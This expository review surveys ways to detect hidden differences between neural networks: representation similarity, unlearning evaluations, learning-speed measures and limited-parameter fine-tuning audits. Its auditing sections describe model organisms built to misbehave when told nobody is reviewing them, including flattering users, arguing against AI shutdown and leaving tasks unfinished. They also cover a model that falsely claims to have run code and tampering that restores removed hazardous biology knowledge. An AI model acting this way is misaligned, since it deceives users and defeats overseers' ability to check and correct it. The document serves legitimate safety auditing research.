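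CKA compares the same Gram matrices after centering, but it divides by the matrices' sizes, so it can't distinguish A from B. Centering can also hide a difference. If we add a silent unit with a constant activity of 10 to network A, the modified network's CKA with the original is still 1. But one training step at x = 1 raises the modified network's output at x = 0 from 0 to 1, while the original's output there stays at 0. Dolgova and colleagues prove that a difference between the centered Gram matrices guarantees a gap in the predictions, but that a gap can also occur without one.

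Gram matrices also explain why a training step at x = 1 affected A and C (the network with the large silent unit) so differently at x = −1. The dot product for these two inputs is −1 in A and 99 in C.

The proposition covers only one training step on the output layer, starting from exactly equal outputs. After that step the error signals differ as well, and training the earlier layers can expose other differences. The gap can be negligible if the learning rate or the error is very small. Still, people often adapt a network by freezing its hidden layers and training only a new output layer, and the formula shows why output tests cannot predict how well this will work.

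### Missing features and later training

Dolgova and colleagues tested the idea on unlearned models by comparing them with models retrained without the removed data. The two kinds of model can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

Removing data can require a model to learn something new. Dolgova and colleagues construct a task with an easy shortcut that works for every example and a more complicated pattern that a small group of examples contradicts. They scale the inputs so that the small group's effect on learning the pattern cancels the effect of the remaining examples, and a network trained on all the data uses only the shortcut. Without the small group, nothing contradicts the pattern, and the retrained network relies on it almost entirely. The small group can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, which proves that a tiny deletion can change what a network learns. However,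 the exact cancellation is artificial, so the result does not show how often this happens.

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, trained on photos in 100 classes. Eight unlearning methods were each used to remove 20 of the classes, with 20 seeds per method, and 20 reference models were retrained for comparison. To find the features that retraining produces, the 75 strongest principal components of each reference model were taken, and those that responded similarly to the images were grouped together. Each feature was then compared with its best match in the unlearned models. The score is 0 if every feature has a good match and 1 if none does, with stronger features counting for more.

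Finally, they froze all the models and trained a new output layer on each to recognize 102 kinds of flowers. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy on removed images | Test accuracy | Missing features | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
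| Further training on the kept data | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels for the removed data | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Models that lacked more of the retrained model's features generally did worse on flowers. The main exception is NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the removed data. Most of these models already had test accuracy three to six percentage points below the retrained model's, so they were not close matches for it. The best comparison is representation unlearning, which matched the retrained model's test accuracy to within 0.2 points but was almost five points worse on flowers.

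Influence unlearning did well on flowers because it had barely changed the model, which still recognized every removed image. The original model also scored 89.7% before any unlearning. All the models started from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, so much of their ability to recognize flowers probably came from that pretraining. The low scores may therefore reflect general damage from unlearning as well as features specific to the retrained model.

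Dolgova and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. For one of the methods, they added the missing retrained features back to the frozen representation and trained the output layer again. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a set of pet photos, but adding random features did not have the same effect.

The comparison used groups of models rather than single ones because retrained models also differ from each other. For ResNet-56, another architecture, CKA between separately retrained models was so low that one unlearning method looked at least as close to the chosen reference as other retrained models did.

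### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can improve a language model by bringing out an ability it already had or by giving it a new one through the training data. Researchers call the first eliciting and the second teaching. The distinction matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power can elicit a dangerous ability that is already present, while teaching it should take more of both.

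Output tests before fine-tuning can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, since both can give the same score. Success after fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may give a model behavior that it would not have produced on its own. The speed of learning is better evidence of whether the ability was already there.

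Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this speed. They record the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, add these losses up, and subtract what the final model would lose on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

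This is the area between the learning curve and the final test loss on a plot of loss against examples seen. If the loss uses base-2 logarithms, it is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, so the area is also in bits.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and both end at 0.5 after 100 examples. If the first model's loss stays at 2 for five examples and then drops to 0.5, its total excess over the final loss is 5 × 1.5, or 7.5 bits. If the second model's loss falls in a straight line, its excess is about 75 bits. Both models have the same initial and final loss, but the first needed far less information from the data.

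A single example can be enough to elicit an ability. A model that can already add might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can show it which kind of answer to give. Teaching a new ability may show little benefit until the data have covered every part of the task. If a task has ten equally common parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues present these as simplified illustrations, not as descriptions of real networks. But *Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, reports that a few bits from one example often elicited a large share of a model's best performance when the ability was already there.

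The measure can be checked with random labels. A model can memorize them but can't do better on new examples, so the expected excess is zero. But the measure also depends on the optimizer and its settings. A high learning rate may give a better final model but worse predictions during training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing results.

### Using learning speed to find hidden behavior

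Researchers first tried this approach on models they had built to hide something. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning brought back the hidden abilities of password-locked models.

In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) compared learning speeds directly. They fine-tuned 36 copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, while the other half chose the harmful one when the scenario suggested nobody would catch them. Matching every model from one half with every model from the other gave 324 pairs. The task was to identify the deceptive model in each pair, using only prompts on which both models gave the same answer.

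In one test, Clymer and colleagues trained both models in each pair to choose the harmful action and guessed that the deceptive model was the one with the higher accuracy by the fourth step. They were right for 63% of pairs when they trained all the weights, which is no better than the 64% they got without any training by comparing how confident the models were in their answers. They were right for 90% of pairs when they used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, at a single layer. This suggests that the number of trained weights matters, although the answers were single letters and the 324 pairs are not independent evidence because they were made from 36 models.

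In 2025, Donoway and colleagues trained even fewer parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

### Training only some of the weights

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas into an auditing method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They collect a few hundred examples of a behavior they want to test for, then fine-tune only a randomly chosen fraction of the trainable weights, usually for 100 steps. Every five or ten steps, another language model scores how strongly the behavior appears in answers to new prompts. They repeat this for several fractions and often divide each score by the score from training all the weights, which adjusts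 for behaviors that are hard to learn fully. They predict that a model with the hidden behavior will reach a high score with fewer trained weights than a control.

The first tests used five model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known hidden property. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review its responses. One model ignored obvious risks. If a user who had not exercised for 12 years asked where to stay before a marathon next month, it recommended a hotel near the start without mentioning the danger. Another flattered users by endorsing bad reasoning, a third recommended tempting but harmful choices, a fourth argued against shutting down AI systems, and a fifth left long tasks unfinished. Each of the five had a control model that was trained on the same prompts but always behaved well.

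Kane and colleagues first tried to separate these pairs with ten prompting methods. Five started the model's answer with a confession, and five had the model continue a text about the assistant's supposed bad habits. Across 100 replies per method, the models with hidden behavior revealed it no more often than the controls. However, a prompt that mentioned the lack of review would have separated the pairs.

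They then fine-tuned each pair on 450 open examples of the hidden behavior, none of which mentioned review. With 5% of the weights trained, the model with the hidden behavior scored higher than its control in all five cases. The largest gaps usually appeared when 3% to 10% of the weights were trained, but for the laziness behavior (leaving tasks unfinished) they appeared at 10% to 50%.

A real auditor may not have a matching control model, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five models on all five behaviors. At 5%, four of them showed their own behavior almost as strongly as after full fine-tuning, but not the other behaviors. The method failed for laziness, which was hard to train into any of the models, including the one that already had it. The researchers suspect the format is the reason, because laziness involves stopping partway through a list, while the other behaviors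 appear in ordinary prose.

The next test used AuditBench, a suite of models in which other researchers had planted hidden behaviors. The training examples were related to each hidden behavior rather than direct demonstrations of it. Examples for a model that was skeptical of AI laws dismissed companies' internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. Examples for a model that refused to help people harm animals showed users' recipes with the meat replaced by plants. The method distinguished all seven models tested from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the LoRA weights were trained.

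Kane and colleagues selected these seven models from an initial 13, however. Following a rule they had registered in advance, they kept only models that clearly showed their behavior when a prompt triggered it. This excluded models that subtly flattered users, promoted themselves or favored Russian interests. The seven successes out of seven therefore provide little evidence about hidden behaviors that are weak or subtle even when active.

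### Why too many or too few weights hide the difference

If too few weights can change, neither model learns anything. If all of them can change, both may learn the behavior completely before the test ends. A simplified calculation shows why the gap is largest in between. Suppose one step of full training closes 50% of the remaining distance to the behavior for the model that already has it and 5% for the control. Suppose also that training a fraction of the weights reduces these shares in proportion. After 100 steps, the models have covered the following share of the distance:

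| Weights trained | Model with hidden behavior | Control | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 1% | 39% | 5% | 35 |
| 5% | 92% | 22% | 70 |
| 25% | 100% | 72% | 28 |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 1 |

In this calculation, training all the weights with one-twentieth of the learning rate would give the same 70-point gap as training 5% of them. If real models behaved this way, limiting the weights would only slow training down. But it may do more, because a small set of weights may be able to strengthen behavior that a model already has but not create new behavior. The weak result for full fine-tuning in *Poser*, even after only four steps, is some evidence for this. Comparing training of a limited set of weights with gentler training of all of them would help distinguish these two possibilities.

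### Behavior that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also trained three ordinary open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, on 450 examples of distressed answers to puzzles. Earlier work had found that Gemma expresses apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation, while the other two do not. With 15% to 25% of the LoRA weights trained, Gemma showed as much distress as after full fine-tuning, while the other two fell short.

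Gemma was also trained on two behaviors it had no known tendency toward: answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. At 5% of the weights, the ratio of its distress score to the score from full fine-tuning was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.27). The corresponding ratio was 0.00 for both Greek and birds.

The 0.89 partly reflects Gemma's distress score before any training, which was already 15 out of 100. The final score was 35 after training 5% of the weights and 39 after training all of them. With no training at all, the ratio would have been 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score from both final scores gives 20/24, or 0.83, which is still far above 0. The ratio also depends on when training stops. Full fine-tuning reached a score of 61 after 20 steps before falling back to 39, and 35 is only 0.57 of that peak.

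The second case avoids the problem of the starting score. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. A large automated search by other researchers found prompts that cause this, but none that made the model lash out at users in about a million attempts or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for all three behaviors on Kane and colleagues' test prompts. With 5% of the LoRA weights trained, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about code (interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10% and recommending drugs at 15%.

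This agrees with the search, but there was no control model, so the three behaviors may just differ in how easy they are to learn. Claiming to have run code is close to what a helpful assistant might say, while insulting users and recommending drugs go against most safety training. The training data also differed in source, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets. Training a similar model on the same three datasets would address both problems, provided it never invented code runs beforehand.

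### Other reasons why a model may learn faster

Controlled fine-tuning measures how fast a model learns. Fast learning can come from a hidden behavior, but it can also have other causes, such as the scale of the weights. B learns much faster than A when both use a learning rate of 0.01, but lowering only B's rate to 0.0001 makes its curve match A's exactly. A tester can check for this effect of scale by repeating the comparison at several learning rates and by using the same rescaling check that works for perturbation sweeps.

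Some models are also quicker to learn almost anything. Suppose that after the same training, the target model scores 60 for the suspected behavior and the control model scores 30. If they score 50 and 20 for answering in Greek, the target has the same 30-point lead on both tasks, which gives no evidence of a hidden behavior. If they both score 20 for Greek, the lead is specific to the suspected behavior. This comparison needs both a control model and a control behavior, such as answering in Greek. The experiment with five models and five behaviors comes closest to it, because each model serves as a control for the others.

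The choice of control model also matters. The controls for the five model organisms had been trained to behave well on the same prompts where the organisms misbehaved. This extra training may have slowed the controls' learning, in which case part of the gap comes from that training and not from the hidden behavior. The AuditBench comparison avoids this problem because its control was the ordinary model that the others came from.

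Format can also cause a gap. If the training answers all begin with "The answer is", the loss falls quickly at first as the model picks up the phrase, whether or not it is learning the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. This is harder for open-ended behavior. In the distress experiment, the scoring instructions counted broken sentences and capital letters along with expressions of distress, so a model could raise its score partly by adopting that style.

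Testing many fractions also makes a gap more likely to appear by chance, and the best fraction varied from one experiment to the next. An auditor should choose the fraction in advance, for example by practicing on models with known behaviors, rather than pick the one that gives the largest difference.

Kane and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and they have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses real cases. They also have not compared it with other methods under realistic auditing conditions. Each run on the 8-billion-parameter models is short, taking 14 to 89 minutes on one chip, but the experiments on those models required 993 runs.

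The auditor also has to guess the behavior before looking for it, because each dataset tests for one candidate behavior. The AuditBench results show that the guess can be somewhat off, but nobody yet knows by how much. A positive result doesn't reveal when the behavior occurs, either. For the model that ignored risks, an auditor would learn that something was wrong with its safety warnings, but not that the model dropped them when told in a system prompt that nobody was checking.

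## What do models with removed knowledge show?

In most of the fine-tuning experiments above, researchers planted the hidden property themselves. Machine unlearning is the best-studied case of a hidden difference that arises in practice. Developers hope to use it to remove personal data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge from models. It also has a standard that most other comparisons lack, which is a reference model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

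Testers need the reference to know which answers to expect, because a model may correctly classify an image it never saw. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, removed 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, some strongly memorized and some weakly. ResNet-18 models retrained without these images still classified 50% to 63% of them correctly. Vision transformers, which had first learned from a larger image collection, classified 86% to 94% correctly after the same retraining. An unlearned transformer that got all 3,000 wrong would therefore not behave like a model that had never seen them. On a scale where 1 means the same accuracy as the reference on all the data, one transformer scored 0.89 before any unlearning.

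### Equal accuracy, different representations

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used seven methods to remove one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18, then compared the resulting models with ten reference models retrained without that class. As a control, they retrained one extra model without the class. The table shows the average CKA between each model's last hidden layer and those of the ten references. It also shows the result of a membership attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in the training data.

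| Model | Accuracy, removed class | Accuracy, kept classes | Membership attack | CKA, removed class | CKA, kept classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 81.1% | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Extra retrained model | 0.0% | 98.7% | 26.3% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 96.9% | 11.0% | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 4.9% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
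| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 4.2% | 0.09 | 0.79 |

All four methods look successful by accuracy, but on images of the removed class, the best of them closed less than a quarter of the gap between the original model's CKA and the extra retrained model's. SCRUB and Amnesiac ended up farther from the references than the original model was.

Some methods moved the representations of the kept classes in the wrong direction. Yong and colleagues compared the average shift in hidden activity that each method caused with the shift that retraining caused. For SCRUB, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.93 on the removed class but −0.28 on the kept classes. For the extra retrained model, the similarity on the kept classes was 0.54.

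These models also differ from the references in some of their outputs. The membership attack, which uses only outputs, gave 26.3% for the extra retrained model but 4% to 40% for the unlearned ones. The experiment therefore shows that models with equal accuracy can differ greatly internally, but it does not show this for models with equal outputs. Yong and colleagues also prove that identical outputs do not guarantee matching representations, as the work on linear networks had already shown.

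The pattern also appears on a larger scale. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos. Several methods came close to the retrained model's accuracy, but every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model, as measured by CKA. Most methods had mainly changed the last layer, and training only that layer gave nearly the same accuracy.

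Kim and colleagues point out that removing random classes is an easy test. A model trained without one breed of dog still learns nearly the same features from the other breeds, so the original and retrained models may hardly differ internally. They therefore also remove classes related to a later task, such as birds before a test on bird species.

A large change in behavior may also need little change in the hidden layers. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes training several text-and-image models to stop giving harmful replies. In one model, LLaVA, training on text alone reduced the success rate of attacks through images from 86% to 1%, yet the CKA between its image representations before and after training was still 0.95. In the other five comparisons, a lower CKA went with a larger effect on image attacks.

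### Sixty-five unlearned language models

Retraining a large language model costs so much that most studies compare the unlearned model with the original and with random guessing, rather than with a retrained reference model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, did this for 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, made with eight methods for removing biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They measured accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

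Five of the tests changed only the model's input, and six changed its weights or hidden activity. The table shows the highest accuracy under each kind of test for the best version from each method. The last column is a score for open-ended answers, which is low if a model can no longer write fluently.

| Method | Before tests | After input-based tests | After tampering tests | Open-ended answers |
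|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
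| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Input-based tests raised the scores of five of the eight models by only one or two points, so these models still appeared to lack the removed knowledge. Tampering brought the scores of seven of the eight back up to between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although it used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the methods, a single fine-tuning step recovered more than 25 points.

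Representation rerouting and TAR show most clearly what the input-based tests missed. The representation rerouting model scored 28% after those tests but 66% after tampering, while the TAR model went from 29% to 36%. TAR's resistance to tampering is less useful than these scores suggest, because the model could barely write.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might extract. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much as the best of the five input-based tests. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a private input-based test from the UK AI Security Institute, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much in 60 versions. All the versions came from one base model, so the pattern may not hold for other base models.

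The missing control is a model of the same kind that never learned the biology. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the recovery came from the weights and how much from the fine-tuning examples.

### Filtering before training or suppressing afterwards

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built something close to this control in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents about hazardous biology before training the others. The simplest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the main training text. They also used circuit breaking, called representation rerouting above, to suppress the unfiltered model's knowledge of this topic after training.

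In ordinary tests, filtering and suppression looked about equally good at keeping the knowledge out of the models' answers. Suppression worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering worked slightly better on questions that did not show the answer choices.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the removed topics. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the models whose knowledge was suppressed after training. According to the paper, fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps or fewer.

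Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles gives cleaner evidence, because the articles teach little about the removed topics. The suppressed models quickly regained their knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Both received the same text, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the suppressed models' weights.

The filtered models are imperfect references because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much. The filter probably took out harmless biology that would have made the scientific papers easier to learn from. A model that lacked only the hazardous documents might have learned the hazardous knowledge sooner.

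Suppression works better than filtering when the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. The filtered models used the passage as well as the unfiltered model did, but the circuit-broken models did not. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of test than either did alone. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

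Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried to predict from a model's hidden layers whether removed knowledge would return. They call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses what it was supposed to keep, and reversible if brief further training restores its performance on the removed data. Ideally, forgetting is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

They compared each model before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, using several measurements:

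- CKA between the original and the changed model, layer by layer.
- The angle between the strongest principal component of a layer's activity before and after the change.
- The distance that a layer's activity moved in the plane of the original model's two strongest components, averaged over the layers.
- Fisher information, which here is the average squared gradient for each weight and so estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight.

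In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues applied 100 removal requests in a row to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and then fine-tuned it on the removed text. The original model's accuracy on this text was 78.9%.

| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance moved before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.000003 | 0.4% | 80.5% | – |
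| Random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | – |
| Random labels | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

The three models trained on random labels were almost equally bad after unlearning, but two of them recovered completely, so accuracy could not show which models had lost the text for good. For gradient ascent, the distance moved clearly indicated permanent loss before relearning began. CKA and Fisher information fit the same pattern. After relearning, CKA was close to 1 at the lower learning rates but stayed low at the highest rate, where the Fisher values also shifted permanently downward.

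Xu and colleagues attribute the reversible cases to small weight changes near the output, which can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier layers intact. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly changed the last layer. Quantization and special prompts did not restore the collapsed models that fine-tuning could.

However, the irreversible models in the table had lost nearly everything. Even on text they were supposed to keep, their accuracy fell to zero and stayed below 3% after relearning. The measurements therefore separated recoverable models from ruined ones, which is easier than separating models whose knowledge was cleanly removed from models in which it was only hidden. Relearning also used the removed text itself, and without a model retrained without that text for comparison, the results don't show how fast a model lacking the knowledge would learn it.

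One method, which changed only the most influential weights, came closer to the ideal. It lowered accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text then raised it to only 31.5%. Xu and colleagues are right to call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because they did not report fine-tuning this model on the removed text, and in their main experiments 10% of that text was enough to restore performance. The method also lowered accuracy on the kept text by 14 points.

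### Does relearning restore knowledge or teach it?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a fine-tuning test may teach a model the knowledge it is supposed to detect. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model that could not have known anything about the invented writers in a benchmark because it was released before the benchmark existed. After they fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these writers, its accuracy rose significantly on questions about others. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that the unlearning had failed.

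O'Brien and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They trained filtered models on documents that Claude had rewritten to contain false biology, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge of biology further. The models' scores often rose instead, probably because the documents helped them find shortcuts in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the biology benchmark that both they and Che and colleagues used.

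Input-based tests may have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode correct answers to 55% of the benchmark's 1,300 questions. They also trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and searched for a prompt that improved the copy's answers. The same prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that a prompt can supply answers, but the original model had never unlearned anything, so the prompt may have drawn out what it already knew.

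The objection is weaker when the test uses very little data. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier result by Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an unlearned model on just five examples from the data it was supposed to keep. Its accuracy on questions about the removed biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples on other subjects can hardly teach so many facts. But they might teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers should also run the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge.

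The form of the data matters as well as the amount. Feng and colleagues removed biology from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using full documents, then fine-tuned each on both kinds of data. Relearning usually needed fewer examples when the form matched the one used for unlearning. They also found that one optimized prompt nearly restored the original accuracy when they looked only at the most probable answer letter, but helped little when they scored the text the model wrote. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model.

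Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when a model relearns forgotten facts, the sentence structure of the fine-tuning data can matter more than its subject. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten invented authors and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and birth date. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, and the other asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the test.

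The similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names much more effectively. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, they did so within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors had no effect. The names being tested did not appear in the fine-tuning data that worked, so the model must still have contained them.

An earlier benchmark reported that training on text about a related subject was the most effective way to bring removed knowledge back. Yoon and colleagues found that the benchmark's models were trained for one pass over datasets of different sizes, so some received more updates than others. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the highest recovery at any step, most of the related text's advantage disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books. Rewording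 the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning made the knowledge harder to bring back.

### Models that relearn more slowly than the reference

If unlearning leaves knowledge behind, an unlearned model should relearn faster than a retrained reference. Direct comparisons don't always show this. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) made image generators forget the digit 1 in MNIST or male faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. It then trained each unlearned model and a retrained reference for 50 steps on 20 images of the removed kind, and measured how much more often the models generated such images.

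On CelebA, models unlearned with any of the four methods relearned faster than the reference, with increases 1.33 to 1.53 times as large. On MNIST, every unlearned model relearned more slowly than the reference. The four methods that preserved image quality gave increases 0.26 to 0.29 times as large, and gradient ascent gave none, but it had also made the images unrecognizable. These figures come from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so the differences between methods mean little, but the contrast between the two datasets is much larger.

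In the MNIST result, the unlearned models learned the digit more slowly than models that had never seen it. This suggests that unlearning also left them resistant to producing the digit, which is a latent difference in the opposite direction from retained knowledge. Mandal and Gottwald take the result as a sign that the models had really forgotten the digit, but a model that had only forgotten it should learn it about as fast as one that never saw it.

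Yong and colleagues' relearning tests gave similarly mixed results. They trained models on five images of the removed class until accuracy on new images of that class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained references reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes over the images. SSD took 25 to 35 passes. Two of POUR-D's three runs took 15 or 16, and the third never reached 90%. Amnesiac failed to reach it in all three runs, although its representations were by far the farthest from the references, so a larger difference in CKA did not mean faster relearning.

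SCRUB recovered in four or five passes, but its accuracy on all the other classes was then 0%, so it may have been assigning every image to the removed class rather than recovering knowledge. The retrained references had also dropped to between 36% and 58% on the other classes by the time they reached the threshold, compared with 77% to 83% for SSD and POUR-D. The results for SSD and POUR-D are therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge, since these models relearned the removed class sooner and lost less accuracy on the others.

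### Must the representations match?

The purpose of unlearning determines whether the unlearned model should resemble the reference internally. Feng and colleagues distinguish several goals. Exact unlearning is meant to produce a model equivalent to one trained without the data, which suits a legal right to have personal data deleted. Approximate unlearning only limits the data's statistical influence. Heuristic unlearning is meant to stop a model from producing certain content, such as hazardous biology, and does not require the model to resemble any reference.

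Even exact unlearning has no single correct representation. The extra retrained model in Yong and colleagues' experiment had a CKA of only 0.80 with the other references on the removed class. At most, we can expect an unlearned model to fall within the range that retrained models cover. Yong and colleagues use this standard to find problems that accuracy misses, and they do not claim that every kind of unlearning must meet it.

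The one-step formula and the flower experiment in the previous section suggest that a mismatch matters more if someone will train the model further. But a developer who releases a model's weights and wants to make hazardous knowledge hard to recover may prefer a model that relearns it more slowly than the reference does, even though that model is a worse match.

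## How are these measurements calibrated, and what do they cost?

A CKA score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect. In the previous section's experiment on removing one image class, 0.80 was normal between networks retrained without that class, but it would be surprisingly low between a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy. For CKA, as for curvature, noise tolerance and learning speed, a tester needs to know how large the measurement gets when nothing of interest differs and how large it gets when there is a known difference.

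### How much difference is normal

Null pairs, which are networks that differ only in their random seeds, show how much difference to expect by chance. Suppose a tester has one suspect network and 19 others that differ only in their seeds, and computes each network's average distance from the rest. If the suspect also differs only in its seed, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it ranks farthest 5% of the time. With fewer than 20 networks in total, the p-value (the probability of so extreme a result by chance) can't be as low as 5%. Yong and colleagues compared each unlearned model with ten retrained references, so even a model that ranked farthest would have a p-value of 1 in 11, or 9%.

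The null networks should also go through the same kind of training step as the network being tested. Two networks trained from scratch usually differ more than a network and its fine-tuned copy, so almost any fine-tuned copy looks normal against that baseline. For example, training LLaVA to resist attacks through images hardly changed its image representations, as measured by CKA. A better baseline for such a copy is the same starting model fine-tuned on a similar amount of neutral data.

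The networks in a null pair can still differ in ways that matter. The BERT copies that Ding and colleagues studied differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but some did far better than others on trick questions. A suspect network that falls within the normal range is no more unusual than the networks used to set that range, some of which may be unsafe.

Gröger and colleagues use a null that requires no extra networks. They shuffle the inputs for one of the two networks, so that its activity for one picture is matched with the other network's activity for a different picture, and recompute the score. They do this 200 times and define a threshold τ that 95% of the shuffled scores fall at or below. The calibrated score is (raw score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21.

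However, shuffling tests only whether two representations have anything in common. Two models that behave alike will usually pass this test easily, so it can't show whether they differ more than expected.

Methods that explain what a network has learned also need an untrained network as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It points out that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

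### Testing the methods on planted differences

A method that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one, so testers also need positive controls, which are networks with a known difference. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity scores, includes several. It checks whether a score can distinguish networks that differ in their training labels, the shortcuts they rely on, or the amount of data augmentation used in training. It also checks whether a score shows layers of the same network becoming less similar as the distance between them grows.

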